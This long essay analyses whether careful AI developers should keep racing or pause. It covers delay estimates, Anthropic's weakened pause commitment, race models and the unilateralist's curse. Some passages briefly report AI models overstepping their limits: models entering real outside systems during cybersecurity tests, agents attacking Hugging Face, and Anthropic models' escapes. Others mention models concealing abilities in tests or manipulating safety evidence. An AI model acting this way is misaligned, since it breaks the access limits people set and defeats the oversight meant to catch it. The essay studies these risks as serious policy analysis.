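The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of these steps using its computer model of AI progress. Its researchers want AI research to pause as soon as possible, so they are not neutral. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), published a day later, gives estimates for the waiting periods from the same model. An earlier AI Futures Project proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), offers a comparison with a much stricter rule.

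| Step | What arrives later | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
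| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| Limiting capabilities research to 15 per cent of computing | The rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

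The six-week delay has such a small effect because it postpones one pretraining run while research continues. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress depends on research labour and the computing available for experiments. Postponing the run reduces neither, and may free some chips for experiments. When the run finally starts, it can use six more weeks of discoveries, so the model should be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

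The 14-day wait restricts research itself, and it applies again to each new model. During each wait, researchers have to use an older model, which slows their work on the next one, and these delays add up. Later milestones slip further, probably because there have been more waits by then and because AI is doing more of the research. But the older model is only slightly worse than the new one, as Gould and Bostock point out, so a 14-day wait delays progress by much less than 14 days.

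The two sets of estimates are consistent, but they come from the same model, so neither independently confirms the other. They are also very uncertain. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant that predicts AI able to outperform top experts in February 2029. Changing one assumption, about how quickly AI learns to judge whether a research result has real value, moved the date to June 2027. This 20-month shift is far larger than any delay in the table. Comparing the same forecast with and without a wait may partly cancel out an error in the date, but it would not cancel out an error in how much research depends on the newest models, because that dependence determines how much a wait slows progress.

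The assumption about rivals matters even more for the many-revolvers objection. Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait would bind every frontier developer, so none could use it to overtake another, but his 14-day wait binds only Anthropic. The table gives the delay when the leading developer has to wait, and it subtracts nothing for a rival that does not wait. If Anthropic leads and waits alone, the worldwide delay to superintelligence is at most 37 days, and a rival 20 days behind would cut it to 20. Once that rival took the lead, further waits by Anthropic would not directly add to the worldwide delay.

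Work that continues inside a company therefore makes up some of the time lost to a delay, and rivals close behind limit how much the rest slows AI progress worldwide. On this estimate, continued work cuts the six-week delay to two or three days. That is much shorter than any plausible lead of several months, so rivals hardly reduce it further.

The limit on research computing slows progress much more because research needs computing every day. In an example by Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing for capabilities research. Cutting that to 15 per cent would slow software progress by almost half under Tadepalli's formula, if research labour stayed the same. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, describe the slowdown from such a limit as immediate, while waiting periods bring benefits over the longer term. They would ideally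 combine the two.

### Whether six weeks is a lot

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks that Anthropic's steps are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Häggström supposes that there will be six more generations of Anthropic's models before the company can no longer stop its AI from taking control. A 14-day wait for each generation would then give humanity 84 extra days.

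Häggström's sum is deliberately generous, because he assumes that nothing happens during each wait. In Gould and Bostock's calculation, research continues during the waits and the total delay is 37 days, less than half of Häggström's figure.

Amodei answered part of this criticism in advance. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be almost half its lead. But if its capabilities arrive only two or three days late, its lead in capabilities can't shrink by six weeks. Anthropic may instead lose six weeks of sales of its next model, and with them a great deal of money and many customers. Amodei is describing how the delay affects his company, while Häggström is asking how much time it gives everyone else.

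Neither of them measures what Anthropic does with the time. If six weeks of work keeps someone from stealing the new model, or corrects a dangerous tendency in it, the delay is useful even if the next breakthrough comes only two days late. The same is true of the monitoring and isolation that OpenAI added during its pauses. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much safer either company's models have become as a result.

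However, the steps would not slow AI progress enough to meet Amodei's own standard. Gould and Bostock quote his September essay, where he said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. They conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time. Lifland thinks many years are necessary.

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unconditionally. Stopping would remove whatever separate danger the company adds. But if Anthropic is only a few months ahead and its rivals carry on as before, a complete stop would delay the first dangerous system by only a few months, not much longer than the 84 days he finds so inadequate. A stop could cause a delay of years only if it changed what rivals or governments do. Häggström supports a policy called Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness, and most of any delay it achieved would have to come from raising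 awareness.

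## The case for a careful developer staying in the race

Amodei's main objection to the roulette comparison is that people can change the odds. In his November 2026 essay, he argues that the chance that a criminal misuses a model depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether anyone holds it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If he is right, the danger depends partly on who is building, and it could rise when a careful company leaves.

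A careful company might help by building the decisive system itself or by making its rivals more careful. Amodei emphasizes influencing rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other defenders of careful companies do want them to be ahead, and far enough ahead to have time for safety work.

Most people would accept that care affects the risk. Amodei goes further and says that the right choices can make it "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and thinks people should stop building things that might kill everyone, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. His earlier *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic looks good to anyone who thinks its methods can solve the problem, but that if the problem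 goes well beyond those methods, the outlook is grim for everyone. In that case all the developers share the same flaw, so one company's care protects nobody.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once rejected part of the careful-developer argument in writing. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that biology laboratories use for dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Each level required its own protections. If the company's models became too capable for the protections it had, it would pause training or delay release until the protections caught up. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same period, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said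 it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

In a footnote, Anthropic said it could move a model to a lower level if, say, defences against biological attack improved, but not because other companies' models were just as dangerous. It wrote that the risk from those models did not make it acceptable for its own models to pose a risk, and that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

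The exception soon grew. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund describe the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for GovAI, which researches AI governance. The second version let Anthropic lower its protections if any rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund say that many people still took the promise to be binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

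Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company explains there that the overall risk depends on every developer. It says that if one paused to add protections while others pressed on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the more careful companies could no longer study how to make AI safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix adds some promises that apply only if competitors act similarly.

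Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that the company felt stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

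Kaplan's remark is a statement of the futility claim, while the policy makes the careful-developer argument. The futility claim might justify dropping a burdensome promise, but it cannot show that anyone is safer because Anthropic carries on.

Williams and Freund report another reason for the change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to pay for expensive protections or to pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. Anthropic kept all its existing protections and has now promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals.

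Chris Painter, who directs the AI evaluation group METR, liked the new openness but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Without a clear limit, a company can persuade itself to accept a little more danger each time.

A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the developer. Anthropic dropped its promise in advance because competition would make pausing hurt. In February the company wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it kept that sentence in July, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would break. That is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it implies that the old promise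 was worth little, and it gives outsiders less reason to rely on Anthropic's next promise.

The sentence about the weakest protections also rests on an unstated assumption about who would take the lead if the leader paused. Its nearest rival would then set the pace, and that rival need not be the most careless company in the industry. If the runner-up is nearly as careful as the leader, a pause makes little difference to how carefully the first dangerous system is built. Anthropic's prediction comes true only if a careless developer is close behind, or if all the careful ones pause together.

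Amodei has since made a different promise. In November he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that people could build AI safely. But he named no test or threshold, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how close the company is to stopping.

### Research on the strongest models

Anthropic says that a developer which falls behind loses the ability to do safety research. This argument has some merit. In its 2023 policy, the company already expected that an advanced misaligned model might be aware enough to conceal its abilities in some tests, and nobody can study that behaviour in a model too weak to show it.

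However, a company that pauses still has its strongest model, and it can give its safety researchers the chips and colleagues that were busy making the next one. Irving has this sort of pause in mind when he proposes moving staff to alignment work. The company's safety research suffers only later, as rivals' models pull ahead and start to behave in ways that its own models do not. A pause of a few months would therefore take little away from that research and might add to it. The argument is much stronger against leaving the industry for good.

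Researchers may also be able to study frontier models that their employer did not build. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and that a White House accord has encouraged the rest of the industry to take similar steps. If the practice spread, a safety researcher could study a rival's newest model. The rival would still decide how to train the next one, and it could withdraw access.

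None of this research protects people from a careless rival unless the rival uses it. In the earlier example of five developers with separate risks, the careful company had to cut each rival's risk by about a tenth just to make up for the danger it added.

### An example for rivals

Amodei's evidence that rivals follow comes mostly from hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has seen more of this than any outsider could, but he also has good reason to remember the successes, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies.

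Williams and Freund give an example that outsiders can check. Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, many modelled on Anthropic's. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous writer CA23 accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The concession is more credible because CA23 thinks the company's strategy is "deeply flawed".

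A written framework is easy to publish, though, and publishing one does not show that a company would follow it if that required a serious sacrifice. Rivals can also copy a company that weakens its commitments. Williams and Freund worry that companies which followed Anthropic's lead in 2023 will use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own promises, especially promises to pause, without adopting the reports that Anthropic introduced in exchange.

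Anthropic did not need to be in front to set this example, either. When it published its first policy, its best model was Claude 2, which trailed OpenAI's GPT-4. Amodei says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works for a company that is not leading, though less powerfully. He also admits that leading speeds up the whole field, so a company might reasonably accept less influence to avoid speeding it up as much.

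Anthropic used to aim for something like that, according to Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and resigned in the summer of 2026. By Zarkesh's account, the company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing ahead as desirable. If the most widely copied policy predates that last change, it is weak evidence for the present strategy.

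### Influence on the law

Laws bind even companies that would never follow another developer's example. Williams and Freund write that the safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This is probably the strongest evidence that a frontier developer can make its rivals safer. CA23 also lists as a point in Anthropic's favour that commercial success is useful for influencing policy.

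Legislators might have written similar laws without any company's framework to draw on, perhaps later or in a different form. A company may also use its influence badly. In October 2026 Mowshowitz compared a leaked Anthropic draft of an AI bill with another proposal, the Frontier Act. He thought Anthropic's draft was stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but it would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure passing it would be better than passing nothing.

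In his November essay, Amodei goes further and calls for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, limit how far AI can speed up its own development, and control the pace of frontier AI. Such laws would bind Anthropic too, and would address the competition it gives as its reason for not stopping alone.

Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that, by Anthropic's own logic, if no developer can safely act alone, the company should push hard for rules that cover everyone. They thought its efforts fell short. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had said that sufficient regulation was not looking likely. That may well have been true, but a developer that uses this as an excuse benefits if regulation stays unlikely, at least while it is ahead of its rivals.

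In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), a long-standing critic of the race to superintelligence, turns the point into a condition for staying. He is not sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if one can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on a greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances. By this standard, half-hearted lobbying would undermine a company's case for staying even if its models were the safest in the world.

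### Getting ahead in order to stop

A careful company might also race now so that it can stop later, when stopping would do the most good. Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read by people who work on AI safety, defended such a plan in his autumn 2026 essay "Against SURA" (SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness").

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition of SURA. As Alexander describes them, its supporters think that a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. They think its employees should quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their company is morally better than its competitors. They also think a country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress without waiting for other countries. Alexander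 objects that SURA includes no plan for what happens if the others keep racing.

He would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. Plan C is his name for what to do without one. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises it in four steps:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race, and get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
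3. They put their full effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up.

The summary comes from an opponent, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who objects that people with much worse aims could follow the same plan. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander stressed that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments. His second was a pause among the safety-minded companies, which he accepted they might fail to arrange.

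An example shows why he thinks SURA would damage Plan C. Suppose company A is one month ahead of company B and three months ahead of company C, and only A and B take alignment seriously. If A and B pause together at the critical moment, they have three months for safety work before C catches up with A. If A has already left the race for good, B has only two months. If both have left, C is in front and the careful companies have no lead to use for safety work. Plan C's prospects therefore get worse as SURA's supporters persuade the companies most willing to listen. Something similar could happen inside a company if everybody who cared most about alignment resigned and left the decisions to the rest.

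Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause would be best. He also accepts Alexander's point that people should prepare for its failure, which he calls the strongest in the essay. But he thinks Alexander exaggerates the conflict between the plans, because the world may need both while one person or group can do more good by working on one of them. He thinks extreme forms of SURA could harm Plan C but expects reasonable forms to help it on balance, though he is not certain. He also thinks that people who resign from the major companies and raise the alarm are obviously effective. Irving accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the case for a unilateral pause.

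Plan C also requires a lead long enough to make a pause useful. CA23 thinks that Anthropic is actually following a similar strategy, in which it races to the most capable AI it believes it can control, pauses to use up its lead on alignment research, and then takes a final gamble. But CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month when the pause begins. If the companies just behind Anthropic also agreed to pause, their joint lead over the remaining developers could be longer.

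The benefit of a few extra weeks depends on how fast safety research goes. As an invented example, suppose that a leader's system carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that a year of safety work at the present speed would halve it. One month would lower the risk to 18.9 per cent, and three months to 16.8. But if researchers using advanced AI could work ten times as fast, one month would lower it to 11.2 per cent.

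The same calculation applies to the time lost by getting ahead. If racing brings the dangerous stage forward by six months and gives the careful company a one-month lead, the world loses a net five months of safety work at the present speed. If research goes ten times as fast during the lead, that month produces as much as ten months at the present speed, more than the six lost. Mowshowitz believes that racing uses up valuable time, which Alexander lists among the assumptions that could support SURA. If that belief is correct, Plan C can still be justified only if AI makes safety research much faster at the end.

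That would require people to trust alignment research done by AI whose own alignment was still in doubt. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its recommendations to the industry, warning that by the time AI can automate research in this way, AI systems may do much of the work behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. Lifland calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous". He considers many years of slowdown necessary, which is far longer than the United States' lead over China, let alone one American company's lead over another.

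Finally, the company would have to be willing to stop when its next model was worth more than anything it had ever made and its rivals were weeks behind. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much justification Anthropic seemed to require for decisions that risked falling behind. Competition has also already led the company to withdraw a promise to pause, and competition would be fiercer when Plan C calls for a pause. Its six-week delay and 14-day waits are weak evidence that it would stop, since they show that it will give up something while it is ahead.

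### Who counts as careful

All these arguments assume that somebody can identify the careful developer. Most of the public evidence comes from the developers themselves. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic explains why it goes ahead with its models, including those it uses only internally, in a more structured way than any other frontier company. But Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. Those reports require independent review only under narrow conditions. Anthropic has clearly published more than its rivals, which makes it easier to criticise but may not make it safer.

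The models' behaviour is more direct evidence. CA23 considers Anthropic's models obviously less misaligned in ordinary use than OpenAI's. However, during cybersecurity tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta all entered real outside systems, as the companies acknowledged. A difference in everyday behaviour also may not carry over to the much more capable models that could cause a catastrophe.

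A developer's conduct under pressure is hard to interpret. In August 2026 OpenAI halted important training while Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI may have been more careful, or it may have had more to repair after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In November Anthropic delayed a training run without an incident forcing it to, but by then it had also learned from its own models' escapes.

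Outside experts can rate companies on their policies, staffing and test results, which helps show a company where it lags. But these ratings do not measure the difference between two companies' chances of causing a catastrophe, which the break-even formula needs. Two companies with very different grades could carry almost the same risk if neither knows how to align superintelligence. For a careful developer with a 40 per cent chance of winning and a safety advantage of one percentage point, staying would do more harm than good if it added more than about 0.7 points of race pressure. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate.

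A company's belief that it is careful may even make it less careful. In *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson (2026), who analyses technology companies' business strategies, argues that Anthropic's belief in its commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively. Thompson writes as an outsider, but Zarkesh describes much the same thing from within, while believing that Anthropic's leaders and staff are sincere altruists. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Compromises on safety then become easier to justify when they help it stay ahead, but each one narrows the safety gap that justified keeping it there.

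As a partial remedy, Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match any competitor that has more effective protections, if it can do so at a similar cost. That would keep it from falling far behind its most careful rivals in protections that are visible and affordable to everyone. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could provide a better check, especially if other companies admitted them too, because the same people could then compare what each developer does when safety measures slow it down.

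## What follows if every developer reasons the same way

Any developer can call itself the careful one. Critics object that if several do, the careful-developer argument permits all of them to carry on. They add that the developers are partly responsible for the race. Each company treats its rivals as a fact it cannot change, and its rivals treat it the same way.

An example with invented figures shows how this can go wrong even if everyone is sincere. Suppose the first powerful AI decides the outcome, and four developers are equally likely to build it. One developer working alone would run a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Each competitor adds one percentage point to that risk through race pressure, so with four developers the risk is 13 per cent. But each developer believes its own system would be five points safer than the others, at 8 per cent. Each therefore puts the total risk at 11.75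 per cent if it stays in the race and 12 per cent if it leaves, so each stays.

In fact all four were equally careful. Any one of them could have lowered the risk from 13 per cent to 12 by leaving, and if three had left, the risk would have been 10 per cent. At least three of them had to be wrong, because only one developer can be five points safer than all the others.

### How the companies began

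On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, which became OpenAI. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

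Altman's email contains the first premise of the many-revolvers objection and something close to its conclusion. He gives no reason in it to think that Google would be less careful, but he did intend the new laboratory to be careful. In June he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and in November, in an email that OpenAI has published, he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

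Musk was more worried about who would hold the power. In February 2016 he wrote that a victory for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The same worry later divided OpenAI's founders. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid a dictatorship by whoever controlled the first AI with general human abilities. They shared his fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create such a dictatorship, and said it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

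Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. OpenAI later complained, in a post quoted by Fortune (2024), that he had told its founders they would fail, "started a competitor" and then sued them. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause on advanced AI. When he launched the competitor, xAI, four months later, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could but that a pause did not seem realistic.

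Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei argues that a careful developer can make its rivals safer, and this argument doesn't depend on beating a particular rival. Even so, over eight years, people who said they feared advanced AI founded three companies that now build it.

The emails are good evidence of what OpenAI's founders believed, but the evidence is mixed on whether each new company made AI progress faster. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms in its own research. The following January Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing its research, it might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free. Competition for staff was fierce from the start. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about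 to make huge offers to OpenAI's researchers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

On the other hand, OpenAI was probably too small at first to set the pace of the field. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that one of Google's AI groups had around 100,000 of the specialised chips used for training, when OpenAI had 600. OpenAI had more influence later, when it released ChatGPT in November 2022 and Google responded with its own chatbot within months. But a company can release a product sooner without speeding up its research, and we can't know how the decade would have gone without OpenAI.

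In his email, Altman also treats whether and when AI would arrive as one question. Even if he was right that nobody could prevent it, AI might have come later without OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and a few more years of safety research might have been worth a great deal.

### A model of the race

The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how teams that all fear disaster can still take large risks. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

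Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters and the less a team gains by cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so it expects to gain εse/µ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever it wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting corners until the gain and the cost are equal, at

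s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least as large as en, cutting corners never pays and everyone takes full precautions.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, worked out from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows only its own | Everybody's capability is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
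| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter. Knowing about capabilities also increases the danger, because teams that know they are weak take risks to catch up. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a high level of safety only when it is well ahead. With an enmity of 0.5, for example, a leader whose capability exceeds the runner-up's by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.6.

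Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster if capability matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to about 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Any team in the model would take every precaution if it had no rivals. A company's good safety record from when its rivals were far behind is therefore a poor guide to how careful it will be when they are close.

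The payoffs also create a problem for the careful-developer argument. Suppose a team has no enmity towards its rival, but expects its own AI to be safe with probability 0.9 and the rival's with probability 0.5. Winning would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.4, which gives the team as much reason to hurry as an enmity of about 0.44 towards an equally careful rival. Believing that rivals are careless thus has the same effect as enmity towards them. If the rivals believe the same about the team, both sides cut corners, and each becomes more careless, as the other feared.

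In a later model by Gan, adding a third laboratory also increases the danger, though this model includes the risk from every laboratory, not just the winner's. Jensen and colleagues modelled players who differed in how careful they were, and found that favouring a careful player reliably helped only under narrow conditions.

### When the most optimistic person decides

Each of the four developers in the example was too optimistic about itself, but none was selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general problem of this kind. Several people can each take an action that affects everybody. They all want what is best for everybody, but they make independent errors in judging whether the action would do good. If each follows their own judgement, someone will take the action whenever the most optimistic of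 them thinks it would do good, even if the others disagree.

Suppose the action is harmful, with a value of −1, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would mistakenly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. If five people decided separately, at least one would go ahead about 58 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the five would approve the action only about 3 per cent of the time.

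People who know about the curse can allow for it by acting only when their estimate of an action's value exceeds a threshold above zero. In one version of the model, where harmful and beneficial actions are equally common, each person's threshold should be 0.54 when two people can act and 1 when four can.

Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example that resembles Altman's email. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb. His disclosure started the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

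The curse also applies to founding an AI company. Suppose ten groups consider starting one to make the race safer, but another company would make it slightly more dangerous. Nine judge this correctly and stay out, but the tenth overestimates itself and goes ahead, so the public hears only from the tenth. A founder's sincere belief that the world needs one more careful developer is therefore weak evidence that it does, because people without that belief did not start one.

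But the model fits this case imperfectly. In the model, an action has the same value whoever takes it, while the careful-developer argument depends on that value differing between developers. One laboratory's entry also doesn't settle the outcome the way one leak exposes a secret, because a fifth company may do more or less harm than the first. The founders knew each other and had similar ideas, so their errors were hardly independent, and even a vote among them would not have corrected a mistake they all made. They also stood to gain money and influence, which the model leaves out and which would make overconfidence more likely.

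If every developer decides for itself whether to stop, the most worried will stop first and the most optimistic will remain. Alexander could use this against his critics. It is equally a reason not to leave a joint halt to voluntary promises, since a halt that needs every developer can fail if one optimist refuses. Bostrom and colleagues include such cases in the unilateralist's curse, comparing them to a veto in the United Nations Security Council.

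*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't support conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress has come from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. Even if the objection is right about the past, most of those dissidents could not have killed everyone by being wrong, so society could survive many such mistakes.

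### Whether good intentions make the plan different

In a November 2026 essay, Vitalik Buterin applies the critics' reply to Alexander's Plan C, in which companies that take alignment seriously get ahead so that they can pause later. Plan C sounds far more thoughtful to him than a post by an American technology entrepreneur that he considers domineering and jingoistic, but he thinks the two plans "amount to basically the exact same thing". In his reading, the reasoning behind both is that AI is dangerous and we are the good people, so we should speed up to get there before the bad ones.

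Buterin wants people to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He borrows a distinction from Alexander's earlier writing between weapons that work better for people who are right, such as sound argument, and weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. A lead in AI is also useful whatever its holder's aims, so Buterin thinks Plan C contradicts what Alexander used to teach. He claims only medium confidence in this argument.

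Buterin also expects that if several groups adopted the plan, laboratories that all call themselves safety-focused would start to see each other's speed or weaker safeguards as threats, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). To protect a lead, each laboratory would have reason to keep more secrets and trust fewer people. OpenAI's founders went through something similar in 2017, while they were still working together.

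Buterin is right about the effect on rivals. A company that plans to pause and one that plans to dominate both build as fast as they can until the last moment, so a competitor who cannot tell which plan a company has will respond to both the same way. But he goes too far in calling the plans the same, because if the company wins, it matters a great deal whether it then stops to make its AI safe.

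In a reply that Pace quotes, Alexander says he never suggested that the better side should surrender unilaterally when a bargain fails. He would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace responds by imagining that drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and that a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had defeated the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

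The comparisons differ in how much danger the well-meaning side creates. A Ukrainian soldier does not risk destroying Ukraine by fighting well, but the citizens' militia attacks the government it says it will restore. Nuclear weapons are more like AI because they endanger everyone, no matter who owns them. However, a country keeps them mainly to deter an attack, and it is not obvious that a half-built superintelligence would deter anybody. The less danger a careful developer adds, the better Alexander's comparisons fit it and the worse Pace's do.

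Buterin's alternative has a similar weakness. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he favours publicly available models, widely distributed defences and oversight across borders, so that safety does not depend on one laboratory. Public models would make it harder for anyone to dominate, but they would also give many more people access to powerful AI. If the risks are separate, each of those people adds to the total risk.

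### A rule for the safest developer

Defenders of the careful-developer argument can answer that a claim doesn't become worthless just because some people make it falsely. People can falsely claim to be surgeons, but that is no reason to stop all operations. Suppose a developer may continue only if it is demonstrably safer than the developers that would take its place. Most developers would fail that test, so the rule would not permit everyone to continue.

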